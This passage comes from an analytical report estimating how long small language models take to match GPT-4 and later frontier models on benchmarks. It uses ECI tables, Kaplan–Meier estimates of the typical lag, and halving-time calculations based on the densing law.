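Qwen2.5-14B scored 79.9% on MMLU in tests by Abdin and colleagues and 80.0% on MMLU-Redux in *Qwen3 Technical Report*. If the two versions are that close at higher scores too, a model under 10 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level by April 2025, a lag of 25 months, and one under 5 billion did so by early 2026. However, stronger models should gain more from the corrections in MMLU-Redux, because faulty questions account for a larger share of their errors. Qwen3-8B's margin of 1.1 points is therefore too small to show that it would match GPT-4 on MMLU itself.

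For the original MMLU, Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Knowledge & Instruction Following on MMLU*, lists Qwen3.5-9B at 88.2%. Wizwand collects results from elsewhere, so its figure is weaker evidence than a developer's own report, but it is consistent with the MMLU-Redux scores. Epoch AI dates Qwen3.5-9B to 24 February 2026, while *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of medical questions and contamination, gives March. The lag behind GPT-4 is therefore at most 35 or 36 months.

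The answer changes if only base models are compared, meaning models before the further training that makes them helpful assistants. OpenAI ran MMLU on GPT-4's base model, but the small models above have had that further training, and most of them reason before answering. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, includes tests of several base models with under 10 billion parameters. The strongest, Qwen3 8B, scored between 76% and 79% in three of MMLU's four subject groups. Even with a perfect score in the fourth, social science, its average across the four would be only 83%, below GPT-4's score. So by late 2025 no small base model in that comparison had matched GPT-4's base model on MMLU, although models of the same size with further training probably had.

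### Programming and mathematics

Phi-3 Medium scored 67.8% on HumanEval in April 2024, solving one more problem than GPT-4. Specialised coding models may have passed GPT-4 sooner, so April 2024 is the latest plausible date for when a small model first did.

That one-problem margin is also smaller than the error from the test set-up. Abdin and colleagues ran both HumanEval and HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more tests for each program. A program that passes the stricter version must also pass the original, so scores on HumanEval+ should never be higher. But Qwen2.5-14B scored 79.1% on HumanEval+ and 72.1% on HumanEval. Differences in the prompts or in how answers were extracted must account for the seven extra points. Phi-4's 82.6% on HumanEval exceeds GPT-4's 67.0% by much more than that, so a model under 15 billion parameters had clearly passed GPT-4 on this benchmark by December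 2024.

OpenAI's table of launch benchmarks has no GPT-4 score for MATH, a set of competition problems, so there is no official threshold. GPT-4o, a later and generally stronger model, can serve as a substitute. Abdin and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 74.6%, Qwen2.5-14B (released in September 2024) at 75.6%, and Phi-4 at 80.4%. If GPT-4 was no better at MATH than GPT-4o, a model with under 15 billion parameters had passed it about 18 months after GPT-4's release.

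GSM8K is much easier than MATH, yet small models' published scores compare less well with GPT-4's there. In *Olmo 3*'s comparison of base models, Qwen3 8B scored highest at 84.5%, well below GPT-4's 92.0%. This is the fairest like-for-like comparison, except that GPT-4 had trained on part of GSM8K's training set. Post-trained small models have almost certainly passed 92%. Google DeepMind reports that its 2026 model Gemma 4 E4B solved 42.5% of the problems in AIME 2026, a contest for strong high-school students, so it should have little trouble with GSM8K's school arithmetic.

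Codeforces ratings measure harder programming than HumanEval does, and GPT-4 did poorly, with a rating of 392. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, scored only 110 when it answered without reasoning first, although its ECI of 131.1 is about five points above the original GPT-4's. A year later, Gemma 4 E2B reached 633 and E4B reached 940. The "E" stands for effective parameters, a count that leaves out some of the parameters the model stores, so both models belong in the class under 10 billion parameters rather than under 5 billion. Different teams calculate these ratings in different ways, so the gap between 392 and 633 is only a rough comparison.

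### Why the dates differ

The gap between 10 months on GPQA Diamond and 25 or more on MMLU is due at least as much to GPT-4's own scores as to anything about small models. GPT-4 scored barely above guessing on GPQA Diamond but was already strong on MMLU, so a small model had to improve far less to pass it on GPQA Diamond.

The benchmarks also measure different abilities. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, much of it designed to teach reasoning, and the model does best on science and mathematics problems. It does badly on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. In tests by Abdin and colleagues, none of the three small models of known size scored above 8% on SimpleQA, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 20.9% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%. MMLU mixes recall with reasoning, so it is harder for a model like Phi-4 to match GPT-4 on MMLU than on GPQA. LMArena ratings depend on which answers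 visitors prefer. An early version of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 56% on GPQA Diamond in November 2024, far above GPT-4, but its LMArena rating was 106 points lower than GPT-4's.

Finally, testing conditions can change a score by more than the margin by which a small model typically passes GPT-4. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% with reasoning on and 79.5% with it off. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.3% on MATH in tests by Abdin and colleagues, while Meta reports 77%. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from strict formatting rules that Llama models often break. In their tests, Qwen2.5-14B also beat the larger Qwen2.5-72B by almost nine points on DROP, a gap that is unlikely to reflect better reading ability. Qwen2.5-14B's 4.6-point lead over GPT-4 on DROP therefore deserves less weight than the margin suggests.

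### How overlapping intervals blur the dates

In most of the ECI crossings, the two models' 90% intervals overlap. A rough calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose the errors in two models' estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution. (Neither is quite true, since the intervals are lopsided and the models share benchmarks.) The width of each interval then gives a standard deviation, and the gap between the two central estimates gives the probability that the small model is really ahead:

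| Small model | Version of GPT-4 | Gap in ECI points | Probability that the small model is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | March 2023 | +5.2 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2023 | +0.6 | 59% |
| Phi-3-small | June 2023 | −0.3 | 46% |

Phi-4's crossing is fairly secure. For Gemma 2 27B and Phi-3-small, the odds of a crossing are close to even, although a table of dates would show one only for Gemma 2 27B. If Phi-3-small's estimate rose by half a point in the next revision, the lag behind the June version of GPT-4 would fall from 12 months to 10 for models under 40 billion parameters, and models under 10 billion would go from no recorded crossing to a lag of 10 months.

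A stricter rule, which requires the small model's whole interval to lie above GPT-4's, gives a later date. In the August table, the interval for the March 2023 GPT-4 extends to 133.4. The first scored model known to have under 40 billion parameters whose whole interval lies above that is Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, a lag of 35 months. Small models had improved a great deal in the meantime, and most of the delay comes from the width of GPT-4's interval. Narrowing that interval much would require new tests of an old model.

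The best single base rate for the lag is 21 months, both for models under 40 billion parameters and for those under 15 billion. This figure is uncertain by several months either way. If Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had been scored, for example, it might have moved the date for models under 40 billion up to September 2024, a lag of 18 months.

### Thresholds that may never resolve

OpenAI's launch table also included three tests that most developers no longer include in their headline results. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag (common sense about everyday events), 96.3% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC, grade-school science), and 87.5% on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The Phi-4 Technical Report omits all three from its main results table. For ARC, it gives only the base model's 1.1-point improvement over Phi-3 Medium, not its score. The 2026 results for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 lead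 with newer tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

Developers have good reason to drop the old tests. When leading models score above 95%, most of the remaining differences come from ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, so a higher score does little to distinguish them. Developers with limited testing budgets learn more from benchmarks their models still fail.

Missing benchmark scores can mislead forecasters. Suppose someone had asked in 2023 whether a model under 10 billion parameters would have a published HellaSwag score of at least 95.3% by the end of 2026. The question could well resolve NO because nobody published a score, even if many small models were good enough. Anyone could check by running HellaSwag on open-weight models, but few people have a reason to. A fair comparison would also need GPT-4's exact prompts and its base model, which OpenAI does not offer to the public.

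Such a case should be recorded as unknown in a reference class. Counting it as a failure would make small models look slower than they are, while leaving it out without saying so could make them look faster if developers are more likely to publish tests on which their models do well.

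## How long do small models usually take to reach an earlier frontier score?

GPT-4 is a single case, so a base rate has to come mostly from later frontier models. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters have typically matched those models' scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro after about seven months, and their LMArena ratings after about a year. On the ECI, the known lags range from 6 to 17 months, and no small model with a score had matched the leading models of 2025 by mid-2026.

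### Models that fit on one graphics card

The most direct study is *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, which Epoch AI published in August 2025. It compares the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that can run on a single gaming graphics card.

The card's memory limits the model's size because it has to hold the model's weights, a cache of the text processed so far, and some working space. The researchers assumed weights compressed to about 4 bits (0.54 bytes) per parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 gibibytes (a unit slightly larger than a gigabyte) for its weights, 6.6 for a cache of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 for working space. The total just fits in the 22.4 gibibytes of Nvidia's RTX 4090. They set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the years when the RTX 4090 was the best such card, and at 40 billion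 for its successor, the RTX 5090, which has a third more memory.

For each of four measures, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of each group's record-setting models over time, then calculated the average distance between the two lines in months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LMArena. The Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the close agreement among those three lags is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent.

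The lag may be longer in everyday use than on benchmarks. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks. The longer lag on LMArena, where visitors ask their own questions, is consistent with that warning, although voters also reward style.

The memory calculation also understates how much memory reasoning models need. Some of them write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would expand the cache to about 15 gibibytes and leave room on an RTX 5090 for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. The size limit rose partway through the period, so some of the apparent progress came from using a card with more memory.

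A trend line crosses a score before any actual model reaches it. If small models set a new record every four months, the first one above a given threshold will arrive, on average, about two months after the line crosses it. Forecasters predicting an actual release should allow for this delay.

### Lags on the ECI

The table below uses the scores that Epoch AI published in August 2026. It covers the models that took the lead on the ECI between February 2024 and August 2025. It excludes later leaders, which had been out for less than ten months when the data ended in June 2026. A plus sign means that no scored model had caught up by June 2026. As before, lags run from calendar month to calendar month.

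| Frontier model | Released | ECI | First scored model under 40 billion parameters | Lag in months | Lag for open-weight models of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.9 | Phi-4 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.6 | Phi-4 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | Phi-4 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | Phi-4 | 6 | 6 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 17 | 4 |
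| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 14 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.9 | None | 15+ | 4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | None | 14+ | 9 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 148.0 | None | 12+ | 7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | None | 10+ | 8 |

Phi-4 has about 14 billion parameters, so the first four lags also hold for models under 15 billion. No scored model that small has reached o1-mini or any later leader, and no scored model under 10 billion has reached any model in the table.

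Several of these results are close. By the same rough calculation used for GPT-4, the probability that Phi-4 is really ahead of GPT-4o is 77%, that it is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 61%, and that Qwen 3.5 Flash is ahead of o1 is 65%. Qwen 3.5 Flash missed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 0.8 points, and an earlier Epoch AI table put its score 0.8 points higher. With slightly different estimates, the entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 11 months instead of 15+.

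The lags would also be shorter if the size limit applied to active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, and its July 2025 reasoning version scores 145.0. If it counted as small, a small model would have passed o1 after 7 months instead of 14, and narrowly passed Gemini 2.5 Pro after 4 months.

### What the missing scores hide

The lags of 17 and 14 months are probably too long. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026, but many strong models under 40 billion parameters appeared in 2025 and have no ECI. The scores collected for the graphics-card study fill part of the gap. This table shows how long it took for a model under 40 billion parameters to reach each frontier score, using data up to August 2025:

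| Frontier model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| o1-mini | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| o1 | 8+ | 8+ | 7 | 8+ |

The biggest disagreement is over o1-mini. In January 2025, four months after o1-mini's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from its much larger R1, that equalled o1-mini on MMLU-Pro (74%) and beat it on GPQA Diamond (62% to 60%). By March, Alibaba's QwQ-32B had passed o1-mini on the other two measures. The ECI draws on many more kinds of test, so these results don't prove that either model would have passed o1-mini on the index. But they suggest that the 17-month lag on the ECI is due at least as much to a lack of testing as to a lack of capable models.

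The lag for o1 is less clear. In July 2025 a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 passed o1 on the Artificial Analysis index, 53 to 52. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B came within a point of it on GPQA Diamond, or about two questions. No small model in the data had matched o1 on MMLU-Pro or LMArena. A lag of 7 to 14 months seems likely.

### Smaller size limits

For smaller models, these separate tests are the only usable evidence. The next table gives the lag in months behind GPT-4o and o1-mini for each size limit.

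| Size limit (billions of parameters) | GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | o1-mini, GPQA Diamond | o1-mini, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 (Qwen3-4B) | 15+ | 11 (Hunyuan-4B) | 11+ |

Lowering the size limit for small models from 40 to 10 billion parameters added an average of three and a half months to the time they took to match an earlier frontier score. Going below 5 billion made much more difference on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, scored 55.9% on GPQA Diamond, above GPT-4o's 49%. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a point above o1-mini, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, 22 points below o1-mini. Judging by GPQA Diamond alone, a 4-billion-parameter model would seem to have caught up with o1-mini in 11 months.

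In 2026, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7% on GPQA Diamond, well above o1's 75%, so models under 10 billion parameters took at most 14 months to match o1 on that benchmark. Alibaba also reported 82.5% for the model on MMLU-Pro, just below o1's 84%.

### Open-weight models of any size

Nearly all small models of known size are open-weight, so a small model is very unlikely to match a frontier score before the first open-weight model does. The lag for open-weight models of any size is therefore a practical lower bound on the lag for small models. This bound could fail only if a developer released a closed small model and disclosed its size.

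In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The change is too small to count as a trend. The lags can't be compared in points because the scores have shifted too much. In October, Epoch AI likened 7 points to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, but that difference is under 3 points in the August 2026 table.

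Three or four months is also shorter than most of the open-weight lags in the ECI table above, whose median is five and a half months. Part of the difference may come from the counting method. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post on GreaterWrong, counts back from each leading open-weight model to when a closed model first reached its score. This gives shorter lags than counting forward from a frontier model until it is matched. For example, Phi-4 scores 131.0, and the first model to reach that level was o1-mini, three months earlier. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.0, had by then gone unmatched for six months. Forecasting when small models will match a named frontier model requires counting forward.

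The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's overview page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

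The lag also seems to depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If small models show the same pattern, a seven-month lag on GPQA Diamond could correspond to nearly a year on questions developers have never seen.

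### Ten frontier models, two successors

The ten rows of the ECI table provide much less information than ten independent cases would, because Phi-4 accounts for four of the six completed lags and Qwen 3.5 Flash for the other two. If Microsoft had not released Phi-4, the next small model to pass all four targets would have been Google's Gemma 3 27B in March 2025, with an ECI of 131.1. Those four lags would each have been three months longer, and the median of all six would have risen from 9 months to 12.

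The four lags of 6 to 10 months all come from Phi-4, so they aren't four separate confirmations that small models catch up within a year. One simple remedy is to weight each small model equally. Phi-4 then contributes one observation of about 8 months, the average of its four lags, and Qwen 3.5 Flash contributes one of about 15 months. With only two observations, the range of plausible lags is wide.

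### Why leaving out unfinished cases is a mistake

In the ECI table, the completed cases took 6, 7, 8, 10, 14 and 17 months, with a median of 9. Four other frontier models had already gone 10, 12, 14 and 15 months without a recorded match. Omitting these censored observations removes mostly slow cases, so the 9-month median probably understates the typical lag.

The usual correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it:

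1. All ten frontier models are unmatched at the start. Small models match one at 6 months, one at 7 and one at 8, leaving 70% unmatched.
2. At 10 months, a small model matches one of the remaining seven. The unmatched share falls to 70% × 6/7 = 60%.
3. GPT-5 and o3-pro now leave the calculation, because their records stop at 10 and 12 months. Four models remain.
4. At 14 months, a small model matches one of those four. The unmatched share falls to 60% × 3/4 = 45%.

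The share of earlier frontier scores that small models have not yet matched first drops below half at 14 months. This estimated median is five months longer than the median of the completed cases.

This correction assumes that the unfinished cases really are unfinished, but the plus signs in the table only mean that no *scored* small model had caught up. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B both came out in early 2026, and neither has an ECI. Qwen3.5-9B came within about two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, so Qwen3.5-27B could plausibly have matched Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. Missing scores also lengthen the completed lags, as with o1-mini. The 14-month estimate is therefore probably too long, while 9 months is probably too short. About a year is a reasonable central figure for models under 40 billion parameters on a broad index.

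### Are the lags getting shorter?

The first five ECI lags listed fall from 21 months for GPT-4 to 10, 8, 7 and 6 because Phi-4 ended all of them. When several frontier models share a successor, the later ones automatically have shorter lags because they came out closer to the successor's release. The next lag rises to 17 months and the one after it falls to 14, following the same pattern.

LMArena offers better evidence of a narrowing gap. In the graphics-card study, Epoch AI found that the best small open models were gaining 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier. That difference can't last indefinitely. At those rates, small models would close the August 2025 gap of 79 points in under two years and then pass the frontier, which is by definition the best model of any size.

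The gap between small models and the frontier on the ECI hardly changed between the two most important small-model releases. At the end of December 2024, Phi-4 was 11.7 points behind o1. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash was 11.7 points behind the leader, GPT-5.3 Codex. Small models and the frontier had both gained about 13 points in 14 months. The comparison is sensitive to timing, though, because Phi-4 was only 5.5 points behind until OpenAI released the full o1 five days after Phi-4 came out.

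Among open-weight models of all sizes, the evidence that the gap is shrinking is mixed. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, much longer than the recent averages of 3 and 4 months. AISI reports that the gap in cyber capabilities has narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. But *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Small models now catch up faster than they caught up with GPT-4, but their lag shows little sign of a steady decline since 2024, so forecasters have little reason to extrapolate one.

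### Is GPT-4 an unusual case?

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, while the 17 leaders after it held first place for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. A model counts as the new leader even if its margin is tiny. Requiring a larger margin would lengthen some of the later leads, but probably not enough to bring any of them close to GPT-4's.

One option is to split GPT-4's lag into two periods. For the first 11 months, no rival of any size matched it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in February 2024, and the small model Phi-4 followed 10 months later. The second period is similar to the lags behind other frontier models, which suggests that GPT-4 was unusual in how long competitors of any size took to match it.

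The next table compares each frontier model's lead over small models at its release with how long small models then took to catch up, again using August 2026 scores.

| Frontier model | Best scored model under 40 billion parameters at the time | Head start in ECI points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | LLaMA-33B (106.5) | 19.3 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yi-34B (116.8) | 10.0 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yi-34B (116.8) | 10.8 | 8 |
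| GPT-4o | Phi-3-small (121.4) | 7.4 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phi-3-small (121.4) | 8.6 | 6 |
| o1-mini | Gemma 2 27B (122.3) | 14.2 | 17 |
| o1 | Phi-4 (131.0) | 11.7 | 14 |

Small models took roughly one month (range 0.7 to 1.2) to close each point of a frontier model's initial lead. This was true even for GPT-4, which had by far the largest lead. The regularity could be partly luck, since the seven rows depend on only two successors, and the missing scores affect both columns. Still, it suggests comparing a new model with earlier models that had a similar lead, rather than discarding GPT-4's history or averaging it in. A new model 20 points ahead of the best small model resembles GPT-4, while one 8 points ahead resembles GPT-4o.

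GPT-5 appears closer to GPT-4 in this respect. When GPT-5 was released, the best small model with a score was Magistral Small, which was 17 points behind. But several unscored small models from mid-2025 beat Magistral Small by wide margins on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so GPT-5's true lead was probably smaller.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, and Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. With faster progress, the next frontier model may start further ahead of small models, unless they speed up too. The lag behind a model that is already out doesn't grow, because that model's score is fixed.

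The effect of including GPT-4 depends on the method. Adding it to the ten cases in the Kaplan–Meier calculation moves the median from 14 months to 17, because the estimated share of cases still unmatched at 14 months rises to 51%, just above the 50% that marks the median. The median is therefore too sensitive to a single case to support a precise forecast.

A forecaster could also choose a narrower class, such as reasoning models only. On the ECI, that class has no completed lag shorter than 14 months, but it has only one successor, Qwen 3.5 Flash. A wider class could include other groups that trail the frontier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Those models had no size limit, so their average is too short to use directly for small models. The range is more useful because it shows how much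 a lag can vary even between the same two groups.

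## How fast does the size needed for a given score shrink?

Each recorded lag applies to one size limit. A forecaster who wants a date for a different limit, such as 3 billion parameters, needs to know how quickly the required size falls. The usual measure is the halving time, which is how long it takes for the number of parameters needed for a fixed score to fall by half. Most estimates lie between 3 and 6 months. Getting from GPT-4's reported size to 10 billion parameters takes seven and a half halvings, so the two ends of that range give dates almost two years apart.

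### The densing law

The best-known estimate is the densing law, which Xiao Chaojun, Sun Maosong and colleagues at Tsinghua University first set out in December 2024 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It describes the growth of capability density, which compares a model's actual size with the size a standard model would need to do equally well. The calculation has five steps:

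1. The team trained reference models, which are small models of several sizes that share one design and one training recipe. Each saw between 10 and 60 tokens of text per parameter.
2. The team then fitted a formula for the loss, L, which measures how poorly a model predicts the right answers to test questions. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, $L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$. The loss falls as either number grows, but by less and less.
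3. A second formula turns the loss into a benchmark score, S. It is an S-shaped curve, $S = d + \frac{c}{1+e^{\gamma(L-\ell)}}$, that rises from a floor of d towards a ceiling of c + d as the loss falls. The team fitted it to other models of its own, with between 0.5 billion and tens of billions of parameters.
4. To rate someone else's model, the team runs the formulas backwards. The model's score gives a loss, and the loss gives the number of parameters a reference model would need. This number is the model's effective size, $\hat{N}$.
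5. The density is the effective size divided by the actual size, $\rho = \hat{N}/N$.

The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. To check the curve in step 3, the researchers fitted it using only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. It predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

Google's Gemma 2 9B had a density of about 3, so it did as well as a reference model with about 27 billion parameters. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, so they did no better than reference models a tenth of their size. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition, so a better reference family would lower every other model's density by a similar factor and leave the growth rate about the same.

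The team then took the highest density that any model had achieved by each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

$$\ln(\rho_{\max}) = At + B$$

Here t is the number of days since the first LLaMA release, A is the growth rate and B sets the starting level. In the first version of the analysis, A was about 0.0073 per day, so density doubled every ln(2)/0.0073 = 95 days, or 3.1 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, which summarises the journal version, gives a slightly longer doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the maximum density grows about elevenfold a year.

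Using MMLU alone, the team found that density doubled every 144 days before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and every 95 days afterwards.

*Small models, big threats*, a 2026 paper on the dangers of models that need little computing power, supports a similar rate with a simpler method. It uses leaderboard results for more than 5,000 open models to track the size needed to reach each score. The size needed for a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, which means it halved about every 3.6 months. The two estimates probably share many models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

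When density doubles, the size needed for a given score halves only if large and small models have the same density at a given date. The Tsinghua team hypothesized that they do when developers make them in the same way and train them fully. Its data suggest that the largest models are often less dense. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models of 2024 but was not among the densest.

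### From a halving time to a date

Suppose that reaching some score takes $N_0$ parameters today and that the requirement halves every h months. After t months, it will be

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting N(t) equal to the size limit and solving for t gives

$$t = h \times \log_2\left(\frac{N_0}{\text{size limit}}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of halvings needed, and h is the time each one takes. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is right, a 10-billion-parameter model is 180 times smaller, which is 7.5 halvings. At 3.5 months each, those halvings take 26 months, so a model under 10 billion parameters should have matched GPT-4 in May 2025.

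The answer changes if the starting size is GPT-4's active parameters. Dataku's *2025 in AI data*, a blog post, estimates these at about 280 billion. That fits the leaked design, which implies somewhat more than 222 billion. Shrinking from 280 billion to 10 billion takes 4.8 halvings, which gives August 2024.

The table shows the dates the formula gives for both starting sizes and for halving times of 3.5 and 6 months. The last column gives the first recorded match with the March 2023 GPT-4 on the ECI.

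| Size limit (billions of parameters) | 1.8 trillion, 3.5 months | 280 billion, 3.5 months | 1.8 trillion, 6 months | 280 billion, 6 months | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Oct 2024 | Jan 2024 | Dec 2025 | Aug 2024 | Dec 2024 |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2026 | Apr 2025 | Dec 2024 |
| 10 | May 2025 | Aug 2024 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2025 | None |
| 5 | Sep 2025 | Nov 2024 | Jun 2027 | Feb 2026 | None |

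With the total parameter count and a 3.5-month halving time, the formula gives a date two months too early for the 40-billion limit and three months too late for the 15-billion limit. Its date of May 2025 for the 10-billion limit also looks reasonable, since Qwen3-8B scored close to GPT-4 on exam questions in April 2025.

However, starting from 280 billion parameters and halving every 6 months works almost as well. It predicts 40 billion four months early and 15 billion four months late. We therefore can't determine both GPT-4's effective starting size and the halving time from its history, because a smaller start and a slower decline lead to much the same dates. The right starting size is probably between the two counts, since a mixture of experts with 280 billion active parameters should do better than a dense model of that size but worse than a dense model with 1.8 trillion.

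Errors in the halving time matter more than errors in the starting size. If GPT-4 were twice as large as the leak suggested, the predicted date for a 10-billion-parameter model to match it would be one halving time, or 3.5 months, later. Adding one month to the halving time would delay that date by 7.5 months.

The formula also assumes that $N_0$ is the smallest size at which anyone could have reached the score on the starting date. A frontier model is the first to reach its score, but not necessarily the smallest that could have. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4 on the ECI, in July 2024. If we start from its 405 billion parameters and use a 3.5-month halving time, a model under 10 billion parameters would match GPT-4 in February 2026. But Phi-4 passed GPT-4 in December 2024 with 14 billion parameters, and starting from Phi-4 with the same halving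 time gives February 2025, a year earlier.

Going from 405 billion to 14 billion parameters in under five months amounts to halving the size every month. That rate is not a sound basis for extrapolation, because most of the apparent progress came from Meta's model being much bigger than it needed to be for that score.

The best starting point is therefore the smallest model that has already reached the threshold. Right after a new frontier model comes out, no smaller model has matched it, and its size is often secret. The formula is least reliable then, and past lags are a safer guide. Once a mid-sized open-weight model has reached the threshold, the formula is more useful for predicting how soon a much smaller one will.

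### The AI Index's 142-fold fall

A widely quoted figure has the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) charts the smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU, from Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). That is a 142-fold reduction, or 7.2 halvings. The models came out 24 months apart, in April 2022 and April 2024, so each halving took 3.4 months on average, which matches the densing law almost exactly.

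But a smaller model had already passed 60% on MMLU when PaLM appeared. About a week earlier, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) had described Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind that scored 67.6%. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, the required size fell only 18-fold in 25 months, halving every 6 months.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced in December 2021, scored 60.0% with 280 billion parameters. It qualifies only if the rule is "at least 60%" instead of "above 60%". The public couldn't download any of these three models at the time, so a forecaster who counts only downloadable models would start with Meta's LLaMA-65B. The choice of starting model changes the estimate considerably:

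| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Date | Fall in size to Phi-3-mini | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 | Dec 2021 | 74-fold | 4.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | Mar 2022 | 18-fold | 6.0 |
| PaLM | 540 | Apr 2022 | 142-fold | 3.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 | Feb 2023 | 17-fold | 3.4 |

Progress was also very uneven on the AI Index's list of models, corrected for Chinchilla. The record for the smallest model fell only from 70 billion parameters to 65 billion in the 11 months between Chinchilla and LLaMA-65B. It then halved more than three times in seven months, reaching 7 billion when Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023. The next halving, to Phi-3-mini, took another seven months.

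The six-month figure averages the slow year with the fast one. It may be too long now that many companies compete to make good small models. The 3.4-month figure from LLaMA-65B is probably too short, because that model's family is very inefficient for its size by the densing law's measure. For a broad exam like MMLU, four to five months seems a reasonable compromise.

### Why compute and price give different rates

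People often quote falling training costs or falling prices as evidence that models are shrinking. Both trends are real, but neither measures size.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. For a dense model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is again the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore halve a model's size and train it on twice as much text using the same compute. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the training data, and scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

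Training compute can also fall faster than model size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tracks the least training compute that has produced a given score on MMLU-Pro. For a score of 15%, the record fell from about $10^{23.1}$ operations, for Google's Flan-UL2, to about $10^{21.4}$, for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Compute fell 50-fold, but the parameter count fell only fivefold, from 20 billion to 4 billion. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the compute figure is so low that it evidently leaves out the larger model's training. A score of 15% is also not far above guessing, since most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options.

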